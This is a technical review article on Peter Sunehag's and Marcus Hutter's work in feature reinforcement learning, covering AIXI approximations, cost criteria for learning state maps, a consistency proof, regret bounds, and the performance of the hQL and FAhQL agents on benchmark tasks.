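# Peter Sunehag's work on feature reinforcement learning and history-based agents

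## Universal agents and the idea of learning a state from the history

Peter Sunehag is a machine-learning researcher who worked at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in the first half of the 2010s, mostly with Marcus Hutter. They studied reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Most reinforcement learning starts from a state, a short description of the situation that a designer has chosen to include everything the agent needs. Sunehag and Hutter instead studied agents that have only a record of their past observations, actions and rewards, and must learn which parts of it matter.

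Sunehag's work builds on two of Hutter's ideas. The first, AIXI, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run. The second, feature reinforcement learning, compresses an agent's history into a small set of states that ordinary reinforcement learning methods can handle.

### Histories, states and values

In *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009), an agent and its environment interact in cycles numbered t = 1, 2, 3, …. In cycle t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ, then chooses an action aₜ. The history hₜ is the string o₁r₁a₁ … oₜrₜ. The environment produces the next observation and reward with probabilities that may depend on the whole history and the latest action aₜ.

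A policy assigns an action to every history. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. The Q-value of an action is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knows its Q-values can pick the action with the highest one without further planning.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and action alone fix the chances of the next state and reward. Chess against an opponent with fixed habits is an example, because the board contains everything that bears on the rest of the game. The Q-values of an MDP satisfy the Bellman equation:

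Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r′ | s, a) · [r′ + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and rewards r′, and the maximum over the next action a′. When the number of states is small, a computer solves the equation quickly. An agent that does not know the probabilities can estimate them by counting. If action a in state s has led to s′ in 30 of 100 trials, the agent estimates the probability of that transition as 0.3.

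Often the latest observation is not a state in this sense. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, use a standard puzzle called Tiger, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and what it hears identifies the correct door with probability 0.85. It gains 10 points for finding the gold and loses 100 for finding the tiger. After a single report, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is about 0.97 and opening that door gains about 6.7 points on average, so the agent has to remember earlier reports as well as the latest one.

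Remembering the whole history does not by itself help an agent learn, because the history grows with every cycle and so no history occurs twice. An agent that counted its visits to each history would never count past one. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, makes the same point with the Bellman equation. If the equation is written for histories instead of states, the right-hand side refers to histories one step longer than the one on the left and never leads back to it. The agent can apply what it has measured at one history to another only if its design treats some histories as alike.

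### AIXI

AIXI avoids this by weighting hypotheses about what produces the history. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, in which each environment ν in a countable class has a positive weight w(ν) and the weighted sum is a mixture environment, ξ = Σ w(ν)·ν. AIXI follows the policy that has the highest value in ξ.

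In the best-known version, the class includes every computable environment, and each environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. As the history grows, Bayes' rule moves weight away from environments that predicted it badly.

The mixture learns with few prediction errors. Veness and colleagues reproduce a bound showing that, in a computable environment, its total expected squared prediction error is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. If that program is 100 bits long, the total is at most about 69, however long the agent runs. The bound covers only prediction and does not guarantee that the agent collects much reward.

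No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so none can compute the weights. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out this problem for the older theory of sequence prediction on which AIXI rests. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can still print one guess after another and eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that not even this is possible for AIXI in its standard form. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, it is difficult to find out that they tie, even though it does not matter which the agent takes. Another is that the usual formula for value over an infinite future conditions on surviving forever. With a different formula, and an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, Leike and Hutter did obtain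 a version that successive guesses can approach, though their result puts no limit on how long this takes.

### Approximating AIXI with suffix trees

Veness and colleagues built the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW, and published the journal version of their paper in 2011. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the mixture over all computable environments with a mixture over suffix trees, and it replaces exact planning with random search.

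A suffix tree uses a variable number of the most recent symbols. It corresponds to a set of short strings, called suffixes, such that no string in the set is the ending of another and every long enough sequence ends in exactly one of them. For binary sequences, {0, 01, 011, 111} is such a set. If the latest symbol is 0, the suffix is 0, but if it is 1, earlier symbols are needed to determine the suffix. For example, the sequence 01101 ends in 01. Adding a 1 changes the suffix to 011, adding another changes it to 111, and a 0 after that makes it 0. This set has four members, whereas a fixed memory of three symbols would need eight.

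To predict with a tree, the agent assigns each suffix a probability that the next symbol is 1. Because suffixes recur, it can estimate this probability by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a suffix, the estimate is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

MC-AIXI-CTW encodes its history in bits and predicts with a weighted mixture of all suffix trees up to a maximum depth D. Trees whose shapes take more bits to describe get less weight. The number of trees grows so fast with D that summing over them one by one is infeasible at the depths Veness and colleagues used, 32 to 96 bits. Context tree weighting, an existing algorithm, computes the exact sum in time proportional to D. It keeps a count of zeros and ones at every node of one large tree and computes a number for each node from the bottom up. This number is half the probability of the data based on the node's own counts (the case where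 the tree stops there) plus half the product of the numbers at its two children (the case where the tree looks one symbol further back). The number at the root is the probability that the mixture assigns to the history.

Exact planning would have to follow every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples possible futures from the current history, drawing observations and rewards from the mixture, and records the average reward along each branch. In later simulations, it favours branches that have yielded high rewards or that it has seldom tried. When its time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

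The drawback is that the search produces no explicit policy, so the agent must search again every time it acts (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014, *Feature Reinforcement Learning*). On an eight-core workstation, Veness and colleagues' agent needed 0.1 seconds per action to play near-optimally in a four-cell maze, and 12.6 seconds in an extended version of Tiger, where each decision required 25,000 simulated futures. At 12.6 seconds per action, one evaluation run of 5,000 actions takes seventeen and a half hours.

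These searches also looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead during training. Sunehag and Hutter point out that a discount of 0.99999 implies an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps, and that simulating that far ahead at every step is infeasible. The benefits of exploration tend to come late, so an agent with a short horizon undervalues it. Veness and colleagues had to add random actions to compensate.

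### Hutter's proposal: choose one state map and solve it

Hutter's 2009 proposal replaces the mixture with a single description of the history. A state map Φ turns any history h into a state s = Φ(h), one of a limited number of states. If the sequence of states, actions and rewards behaves like an MDP, the agent can estimate the probabilities by counting, solve the Bellman equation, and choose the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. Hutter proves in the 2014 paper that when the match is exact, the Q-values of a history equal those of its state, so the agent loses nothing by using the state instead of the full history.

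Suitable maps exist for many problems. In classical physics the last two observations of an object's location will do, since together they fix its position and velocity. In a series of clinical trials, running totals of the outcomes are enough. Designers usually find such maps by hand. Hutter wanted the agent to find them, and for that he needed a score that depends only on the history so far:

Cost(Φ | h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ)

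CL stands for code length, the number of bits it takes to write something down. For n symbols of m kinds, the code length is about n·H + ½(m − 1)·log n, with logarithms to base 2. H is the entropy per symbol, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a constant sequence. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the symbol frequencies. Since n data points determine a frequency only to within about 1/√n, ½ log n bits are enough for each. Hutter applies the formula separately to the states that followed each pair of state and action, and to the rewards that followed each combination of state, action and next state. More states therefore mean more frequencies to encode.

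An earlier version, in Hutter's *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), includes only the code lengths of the states and rewards. The code length of the map is used to pick the simplest among maps that agree on the history so far but would differ on longer ones. Hutter allows dropping this term when all the candidate maps are simple.

Hutter's example shows how the cost behaves. The observations are fair coin flips, 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one, so it ranges from 0 to 3. There is only one action, the reward code depends only on the new state, and the maps add nothing to the cost. The candidate maps keep the last k observations. The formulas below are Hutter's, where n is the number of steps of experience, and the figures in bits are calculated from them.

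| Observations kept | States | Cost | After 20 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2n + 1.5 log n | 46 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 2n + 4 log(n/2) | 53 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | n + 12 log(n/4) | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | n + 40 log(n/8) | 73 | 1,279 |

With a single state, the state sequence takes no bits to encode, but the rewards look like random draws from four values and take 2 bits each. With two observations, the state determines the reward, and each step needs only 1 bit, for the coin flip. Adding a third observation doesn't improve any prediction, and after 1,000 steps it has raised the logarithmic term from about 96 bits to 279. If Φ keeps the entire history, no state repeats and the code no longer works.

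The best map also depends on the amount of data. After 20 steps the one-state map still has a slightly shorter code length than the correct one, though the figures for 20 steps are rough because the formulas ignore constants. Keeping one observation is worse than keeping none for either amount of data, because the bit it saves in coding each reward is used to code the state. A search that lengthened the memory one step at a time and accepted only improvements would therefore never leave the one-state map. Hutter's search can get past such points because it accepts a map with a longer code length with some small probability.

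Hutter's concrete algorithm searches over maps represented by suffix trees, where the state is the suffix that matches the history. Each step of the search splits a suffix into longer ones, such as 0 into 00 and 10, or merges them again. In *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, Hutter and Sunehag (2010) call a suffix set closed if the previous state and the new symbol always determine the next state. The set {0, 01, 011, 111} is closed. The set {1, 00, 010, 110} is not closed because, if the state is 1 and a 0 arrives, the next state is 010 or 110 depending on the symbol before the 1, which the state doesn't include.

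Even with a map, the agent needs a reason to explore, because its estimates are poor for actions it has rarely tried. Hutter therefore adds an imaginary state with a very high reward. The agent assumes that every action may lead there, with a probability that shrinks each time it tries that action.

Hutter argued for the cost using the small example and the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis that compresses the data best. He conceded that the principle does not strictly apply, because the states are a construct of the map and the code leaves out the observations. He did not prove that the map with the lowest cost is eventually the right one. A year later, he and Sunehag proved this for a closely related criterion.

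### Who did what

Hutter made the 2009 proposal alone, and Sunehag did not co-author MC-AIXI-CTW. The preprint of the consistency proof lists Hutter first, but Sunehag is first author of the published version, *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2010). He is also first author of *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011), which derives AIXI from demands on an agent's behaviour such as rationality and time consistency. In 2013 he was first author of a paper for the conference on Artificial General Intelligence about agents that add hypotheses as they learn.

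Two students, Phuong Nguyen and Mayank Daswani, led the papers that turned Hutter's proposal into working agents. Nguyen is first author of the 2011 and 2012 papers, which use suffix trees, and Daswani is first author of the 2013 paper that added Q-learning. Sunehag still gave ANU as his affiliation in his 2014 review with Daswani and Hutter. He had moved to Google DeepMind in London by August 2015, when his article with Hutter on rationality and optimism appeared.

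## Proof that the criterion ends up choosing the right states

Hutter had left open whether minimising his cost is the right way to choose a state map, and he and Sunehag answered part of this question in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*. They mostly studied a simpler setting with no actions, in which a program only predicts a sequence y₁, y₂, … of symbols from a finite alphabet. They asked whether choosing the map with the lowest cost is consistent in the statistical sense, meaning that with enough data the program stops picking maps that predict worse than the best one available.

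### The maps and their cost

The maps in the paper are finite-state machines. A machine starts in some state and updates it with each new symbol by a fixed rule, sₙ = ψ(sₙ₋₁, yₙ), without rereading the history. The closed suffix sets of the previous section are machines of this kind. The main theorem also requires bounded memory, which means some fixed number of the latest symbols always determines the state. A machine that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s has only two states but lacks bounded memory, because a 1 from arbitrarily long ago still affects its current state.

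The program runs a map over the data and counts two things for each state s: how often each state s′ came next, and how often each symbol y occurred together with s. The resulting frequencies, θ̂ₙ, define a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol in each. The cost of the map is

Costₙ(Φ) = −log Pr(y₁ … yₙ | θ̂ₙ) + pen(n, S)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the fitted model. The penalty pen(n, S) increases with n and with the number of states S, but pen(n, S)/n must tend to 0 as n grows. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for example, adds ½ log n for each free parameter.

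In this example, a binary source repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9. The table gives the cost, with the BIC penalty, of maps that remember no symbols, the last symbol or the last two symbols. Each state has one free parameter, the probability that the next symbol is 1.

| Symbols remembered | States | Bits per symbol | Penalty at n = 1,000 | Cost at n = 1,000 | Cost at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
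| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1,005 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.469 | 10 | 479 | 469,016 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.469 | 20 | 489 | 469,036 |

Without memory, the source looks like a fair coin. Remembering one symbol saves more than half the bits, and remembering a second saves no more. On real data, the four-state map would fit slightly better than the table shows because its extra parameters adapt to chance fluctuations, but the gain averages only one or two bits.

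### The proof

Hutter and Sunehag first show that the estimated frequencies converge. They assume that the data come from a bounded-memory machine that can get from any of its states to any other. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of every finite pattern then converges with probability one. In the two-state map above, a move from state 0 to state 1 is an occurrence of the pattern 01, so its frequency converges too. The same holds for any bounded-memory machine, because each of its states is a group of suffixes of some fixed length.

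Next they use an older theorem on hidden Markov models. If the true parameters are θ₀ and the program encodes the data with parameters θ, the number of bits per symbol converges to the cross-entropy H(θ₀, θ). This is lowest exactly when θ gives the same distribution over sequences as θ₀. The convergence is uniform over the parameters, which the proof needs because the program re-estimates them after every symbol.

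A map with a higher cross-entropy therefore uses a roughly constant number of extra bits per symbol. In the example, the one-state map uses 0.531 extra bits per symbol, or 531 after 1,000 symbols, while its penalty is only 5 bits smaller. Since the penalty grows more slowly than n, the extra bits eventually outweigh any saving in the penalty. With finitely many maps, the program never picks an inferior one after some point.

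The main result, Theorem 26, combines these steps. Suppose that the class of maps is finite, that every map in it is a bounded-memory machine, and that an ergodic bounded-memory machine generates the data. Then, with probability one, there is an N such that for every n ≥ N, the lowest-cost map is one whose estimated parameters converge to the optimal ones.

The theorem gives no estimate of N, which depends heavily on the source. If the binary source repeated its last symbol with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the two-state map would typically need about 650 symbols to score better than the one-state map. With probability 0.51, it would need about 25,000. The theorem also does not single out the smallest map. The two-state and four-state maps both converge to the optimal parameters, so choosing either is consistent with the theorem, although the penalty favours the smaller map.

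### Infinite classes and an unproved conjecture

A finite class usually means that a designer has set a limit on memory in advance. Without a limit, larger maps become a problem, because a map that splits the states of another always fits the data at least as well. Van Handel (2009), in *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation*, notes that this is why maximum likelihood without a penalty fails to find how many past symbols a source depends on. The penalty must therefore grow fast enough to outweigh the better fit, but slowly enough not to hide real differences.

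Hutter and Sunehag extend their result to countably infinite classes under two conditions. First, for every k, the class must contain only finitely many maps with at most k states, which is true of suffix trees and of machines with bounded memory. Second, from some time on, the extra penalty for any model with more states than the optimal one must exceed its gain in fit. The program then stops considering larger maps, and the finite proof covers the rest. They cite log n times a cubic polynomial in the number of states as a penalty known to be large enough for hidden Markov models. They conjecture that the much smaller BIC penalty is also enough.

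Several related results support the conjecture. According to van Handel, Csiszár and Shields had already proved that BIC finds the right order of a Markov chain even with no upper limit on the order. For suffix trees, *Context Tree Selection* (2010) proves consistency for suitable penalties and bounds the probability of choosing too large a tree, without limiting the height of the candidates. *Oracle approach and slope heuristic in context tree estimation* (2011) reports that penalties of the BIC form are consistent for finite trees whatever constant multiplies them. But the conjecture also covers machines that group suffixes in ways no tree can, and it does not follow from these results.

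García and González-López (2010), in *Minimal Markov Models*, allow arbitrary groupings, but only of histories of one fixed length, which makes the class finite. They proved that BIC eventually finds the smallest grouping that loses no information, but their simulations show that this can take a lot of data. For a source with three symbols, a memory of three steps and five groups, their BIC-based method chose the wrong grouping in 80% of samples of 4,000 symbols and in 16% of samples of 10,000. When they started from the correct suffix tree and only merged its states, the error rate at 10,000 symbols fell to 0.7%.

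### Side information

A program may receive a second sequence, x, that it does not need to predict but that may help it predict y. It can apply Cost to the pairs (x, y), and Theorem 26 still holds. But the map must then also keep whatever helps to predict x, so it may need many more states.

Hutter and Sunehag compare two alternatives to Cost that Hutter introduced in 2009. ICost replaces the first term of Cost with −log Pr(y₁ … yₙ), the code length of y alone, where the probability sums over all possible values of x and the states. OCost adds the code length of the states to the code length of y given the states. The consistency theorem carries over to ICost, but "optimal" then means only that the model gives the best long-run code for y. Information in x that helps predict y only a few steps ahead does not change the long-run code length, so a program that minimises ICost may discard it.

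Suppose that y is a sequence of fair coin flips and that each x gives the next flip. A map that remembers the latest pair makes y perfectly predictable one step ahead. Under ICost, however, y on its own is still a sequence of fair coin flips, so it takes 1 bit per step with any map. The one-state map has the smaller penalty, so the program selects it and loses the perfect forecast.

OCost does no better here. Remembering the pair removes the bit needed to encode y but adds one to encode the state, since each new announcement is random. Applying Cost to the pairs gives the right answer, because encoding them takes 2 bits per step without memory and 1 bit with it. Hutter and Sunehag show that OCost equals this joint cost if the states always reveal the latest pair, as they do in any non-empty suffix tree. They warn that with other maps OCost may select too few states.

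### What the paper proves for agents that act

The paper ends with a short section on agents, in which the observations and actions become the side information x and the rewards become the sequence y. By Theorem 34, ICost is consistent for a finite class of machines with bounded memory if a machine of the same kind generates the environment ergodically and the frequency of every action converges in each of that machine's states.

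An agent that settles on a fixed policy meets the condition on actions. But an agent can also meet it by giving up on an action it has hardly tried, and the theorem does not ensure that the agent explores enough to find a good policy. Hutter and Sunehag leave the choice of actions to later work.

Even with good exploration, the map that ICost selects may be useless for acting. Suppose that each observation is a fair coin flip, and that the agent gets a reward of 1 if its next action matches the observation and 0 otherwise. While the agent explores by acting at random, its rewards are also fair coin flips, and remembering the observation does not shorten their code. ICost therefore favours a map with a single state. With that map, the agent can earn only ½ per step on average, whereas it could earn 1 by remembering the observation. Hutter's original cost has the same problem in this example,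 because remembering the observation saves one bit on the reward but uses one bit to encode the observation.

In their 2014 review, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter write that the consistency of the original cost "was proven" in the 2010 paper, and mention no conditions. The claim is fair for prediction with a finite class of bounded-memory maps whose states reveal the latest symbols. It is too strong for agents, because Theorem 34 concerns ICost, not the original cost, and consistency in the theorem's sense does not imply good actions.

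### Guarantees on reward

Other researchers dropped code length and judged maps by the rewards they lead to. In *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013, first published in 2011), Maillard, Munos and Ryabko consider an agent with a finite set of maps. They assume that at least one map turns the environment into an MDP, and they assume nothing about the others. They measure the agent's regret after T steps, which is the reward that the best policy for the right map would earn on average minus the reward that the agent collected.

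Their algorithm, BLB, works in stages that double in length. In each stage it first tries every map for an equal time, using an existing method for learning MDPs. It then continues with the map that has the highest lower bound on its reward, and drops that map for the rest of the stage if the rewards fall below the bound. BLB never identifies the right map, but using a wrong one does no harm as long as it yields as much reward as the right one would.

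The regret of BLB after T steps grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the regret after a million steps is 10,000, or 1% of the maximum total reward, since each step gives a reward of at most 1. The bound also contains a fixed term that can be as large as 2ᴰ, where D, the diameter, is the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect.

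For a single known MDP, regret can grow no more slowly than √T, which is 1,000 after a million steps. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) claimed this rate for an algorithm that chooses the map with the highest predicted reward. *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues, 2019) reported that this result was invalid because its proof relied on an earlier analysis that contained a mistake. The later paper proved the √T rate for a simpler algorithm, which also picks the map with the highest predicted reward but discards it if the actual rewards fall further below the prediction than a true MDP would allow.

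Sunehag's co-author Phuong Nguyen led an extension of BLB to infinitely many maps. *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm that adds maps over time, with episode k lasting 2ᵏ steps and considering k² maps. The regret still grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, but without BLB's term exponential in the diameter.

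However, maps far down the list are added very late. The 100th map joins in episode 10, after about 1,000 steps, and the 400th in episode 20, after about a million. The 10,000th would join only after about 10³⁰ steps. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest drawing maps at random with probabilities that favour short descriptions, so that simple maps tend to come early. Maps can also be added faster, but this increases the regret.

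All these bounds assume that some map in the set yields an exact MDP. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) relaxes this assumption by giving each map a margin of error in the reward test. With high probability, a map keeps passing the test if its margin is at least as large as its true error.

### States that do not form an MDP

In his 2014 paper on extreme aggregation, Hutter showed that a map can be useful without producing even an approximate MDP. Suppose that, for every action, all histories that share a state have optimal Q-values within ε of each other. The next-state probabilities may still differ between these histories. Averaging them over the histories in each state gives an artificial MDP. Hutter proved that the best policy for this MDP has a value in the real environment within 2ε/(1 − γ)² of the optimum, so it is optimal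 when ε is 0.

His example has four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a map that keeps only the second digit. After 00, the second digit of the next observation is 0 with probability ½, but after 10 it is never 0, so the two merged states do not form an MDP. But the rewards give 00 and 10 the same value, and likewise 01 and 11, so merging them loses nothing. A criterion based on predicting the observations would keep all four as separate states.

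Two situations can't be merged just because they share the same best action. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that cares only about the next reward should choose action α in both of two situations. Action α earns 1/6 in the first situation and 1 in the second, while β earns 0 and 1/2. Action α always leads to the first situation, and β leads to each half the time. If the agent merges the two situations and averages the rewards it sees under each action, α appears to earn 1/6 and β 1/4, so the agent wrongly picks β.

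Hutter also derived a limit on the number of states needed in any environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent accepts a loss of ε′ in value, then (3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))ᴬ states are enough, where A is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a loss of 1 out of a maximum value of 10, this comes to 9 million. This result relies on a map that groups histories by their optimal Q-values, which a learning agent does not know.

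Hutter concluded that requiring an approximate MDP, as the earlier criteria did, is "overly restrictive". Replacing those criteria is difficult because an agent cannot judge a map solely from the MDP it produces. Even a single-state map yields an MDP whose Bellman equation has an exact solution. He proposed comparing each map with finer ones and merging states only if their Q-values and best actions agree in the finer map. With unlimited data and a rich enough class of maps, this exhaustive search finds the smallest map that preserves the optimal Q-values and policy. He only outlined a method for finite data.

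## Agents built on learned states, from suffix trees to Q-learning

Hutter's 2009 proposal included no experiments. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) built the first working agent based on it in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. Over the next two years, the ANU group changed how the agent searches for a state map, then the kind of map, and finally the cost function.

### Searching over suffix trees

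The 2011 agent takes 5,000 random actions and searches for the suffix tree with the lowest cost on that history. It then solves the resulting MDP and keeps adjusting the Q-values as it acts. The search is hard because the trees branch on past actions as well as past observations, so their number grows very quickly with depth. For a task with six observations and four actions, the formula in the paper gives 65 trees that use at most one step of history and about 3 × 10⁴³ that use at most two.

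The agent therefore splits and merges suffixes at random, as in Hutter's search. A setting called the temperature controls how readily it accepts a worse tree. Ten searches run side by side at different temperatures and occasionally swap trees, so a promising tree moves to a cooler search that refines it. Nguyen and colleagues also changed Hutter's cost function. They gave the reward code nine times the weight of the state code. They also cut the penalty for parameters to a tenth, because the full penalty can rule out the right tree when there are only a few thousand steps of data.

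On four small tasks, the agent eventually earned about as much reward as MC-AIXI-CTW, and it finished in minutes where MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. But a random search may not find a good tree in the time available. *Context Tree Maximizing* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) replaced the random search with an exact calculation. The method resembles context tree weighting, except that at each node it keeps the better of the two options (stop here, or look one symbol further back) instead of adding them up, which leaves a single tree. The new agent matched MC-AIXI-CTW on six tasks in about a tenth of the time.

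One of the six was Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player senses only its surroundings. Each observation has 16 bits, so there are up to 65,536 possible observations, and splitting a single leaf of an ordinary suffix tree adds a branch for each. The 2011 agent could not handle this, but the 2012 agent could because it reads observations bit by bit. It needed 100 million steps, and its trees took so much memory that it discarded them at the start of every learning round and built new ones from the latest round alone.

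Suffix trees also handle long memories badly. In the T-maze, a signal at the start of a corridor indicates which way the agent should turn at the far end, and a suffix tree has to be as deep as the corridor is long. *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) uses trees in which a leaf can point back to a node higher up. The agent reads its history backwards, and when it reaches such a leaf, it jumps to that node and continues with the next older symbol. This lets an agent with a small tree skip any number of blank corridor observations until it reaches the signal.

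In corridors of up to 100 steps, the looping agent found the best policy in at least nine runs out of ten after 50,000 steps of experience. The ordinary suffix-tree agent failed in corridors longer than 5 steps. A recurrent neural network succeeded in seven runs out of ten at length 100 after about 2 million steps, but Daswani and colleagues took that figure from an earlier publication rather than rerunning the method. Loops increase computation time because the agent may have to read back to the start of its history at every step.

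Most failures came from poor exploration. In the failed runs, the agent had reached the goal at most twice. A map receives little or no penalty for predicting a reward badly if that reward hardly ever occurs in the data, so the search was unlikely to drop a bad map, and the bad map kept the agent away from the goal.

### Scoring a map by its Q-values

With suffix trees, the cost still favours predicting details of the observations that are irrelevant to reward, and changing the search or the trees does not fix this. *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) proposes scoring a map by how well it supports Q-values instead.

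Q-learning is a standard method for learning Q-values without estimating any transition probabilities. After each step it computes

Δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ · max Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The first two terms are the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The last term is what the agent had expected. Q-learning then moves Q(sₜ, aₜ) a small fraction of the way towards the sum of the first two terms. It learns the values of the best policy even from data that other policies produced, provided they keep trying every action in every state. The new agent, hQL, relies on this because its history comes from a series of different policies.

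The cost of a map φ is

Cost_QL(φ) = min_Q ½ Σ Δₜ² + (β/2) · |S| · |A| · log₂ n

Here n is the length of the history, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and β is a constant that weights the size of the Q-table.

This cost works on the earlier example of matching a coin flip, where ICost and Hutter's original cost both fail. While the agent acts at random, a one-state map leaves an average squared error of 0.25 per step, and a map that records the flip leaves none. With β = 1, the map that records the flip has the lower cost after about 44 steps.

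hQL starts with 200 random actions. It then searches for a map by simulated annealing, which is a single random search with a falling temperature. For every map it tries, it relabels the whole history with that map's states, runs Q-learning through the relabelled history until the values settle, and computes the cost from the resulting errors. After 10 such trials it runs Q-learning on the chosen map and acts on the result for an epoch of 100 steps. Then it repeats the search on the longer history. In the first 50 epochs it takes a random action 10% of the time.

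The second version, FAhQL, computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of features instead of storing it in a table. An event feature is 1 if a particular observation occurred a particular number of steps ago, and 0 otherwise. A bit feature does the same for a single bit of an observation. The search adds or removes one feature at a time, and the penalty depends on the number of weights instead of the number of table entries. This makes the model much smaller for Pocman, because the agent can use one bit of a past observation without a separate state for each of the 65,536 possible observations.

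A weighted sum over single events can't represent a reward that depends on whether the last two observations were equal. Tiger happens to suit the method. By the odds given earlier, opening a door is worth 6.7 points on average after two reports in its favour, −45 after conflicting reports and −96.7 after two reports against it. These values are evenly spaced, so a sum with one contribution per report fits them exactly.

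### Results on Tiger, Cheese Maze and Pocman

On the two small tasks, Daswani and colleagues ran each agent 30 times for 100 epochs. In Tiger, hQL, FAhQL and the 2011 agent performed almost identically. Both suffix-tree agents learned maps with seven states, or 21 table entries with three actions, so the new cost function did not produce a smaller map than the old one. FAhQL, the linear version, usually needed only 15 to 18 weights.

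Cheese Maze is an eleven-cell maze in which the agent senses only the walls around it, and several cells look the same. hQL learned fastest, while the 2011 agent reached the best policy only in the last few epochs. hQL needed at least 64 table entries (16 states with four actions each), and FAhQL generally needed 36 weights.

Pocman was the large test. It was feasible to run it only once per agent.

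| Agent | Cores | Memory | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96-bit memory | 8 | 32 GB | 60 hours | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48-bit memory | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 hours | 350,000 |
| FAhQL | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 hours | 350,000 |

The 96-bit version of MC-AIXI-CTW, which planned four steps ahead, ran out of memory. The comparison therefore uses a reduced version that had a two-step memory and planned two steps ahead, whereas FAhQL could use the last four observations. Daswani and colleagues argue that the shorter memory may even have helped, since good play depends mostly on the adjacent squares.

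FAhQL used about a thirty-sixth of the memory and about a third of the time, on one core instead of eight. Part of the memory saving came from deleting old data, which kept the history at about 100,000 steps.

The evidence on rewards is weaker. The 2013 paper calls the two agents' performance "comparable". The 2014 review by the same three authors says that hQL "outperformed" MC-AIXI-CTW on Pocman, and Daswani's thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, also reports that hQL performed better. A single run against a reduced version of MC-AIXI-CTW supports the earlier wording, since it can't show how much either agent's score would vary between runs.

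### Noise, tuning and a changing policy

The squared error in Cost_QL includes chance variation as well as mistakes in the Q-values. Some of that variation doesn't affect how maps are ranked. For example, a reward that is 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, whatever the agent does, adds 0.25 to every map's average squared error per step.

Random next states are a bigger problem, as a small example shows. At each step the agent sees a fair coin flip. After heads, going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 0. After tails, left gives 0 and right gives 1. An agent that remembers the flip can average a reward of 5.5 per step, and one that does not can average 5 by always going left. The figures below assume random actions and γ = 0.99, the discount in the 2013 experiments.

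| Map | Q-values used | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One state | From Q-learning | 12.6 |
| Two states | From Q-learning | 19.8 |
| Two states | Chosen to minimise the error | 6.7 |

With two states, Q-learning finds the correct values, but the error stays large because the next flip is unpredictable. Heads is worth 9 more than tails, so every Δₜ is about 4.5 or −4.5. The values that minimise the error are within about 3 of each other, which reduces the effect of the flip but makes them wrong as Q-values.

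The formula specifies the minimum, which would select the two-state map here. hQL instead computes the error from Q-learning's values, which would select the one-state map. Daswani and colleagues note the variance term but treat the two calculations as equivalent when the Q-values are in a table. They are equivalent for the expected error in each state, where chance averages out, but not for the sum of squares in the cost.

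The example also shows that a change of policy can reverse the ranking of the two maps. An agent with the one-state map goes left 95% of the time if a tenth of its actions are random. On data from that policy, the one-state map has an average squared error of 23.8, against 19.8 for the two-state map. The paper sketches a consistency argument like the one from 2010, but notes that hQL can't guarantee the settled frequencies the argument requires, because the policy keeps changing.

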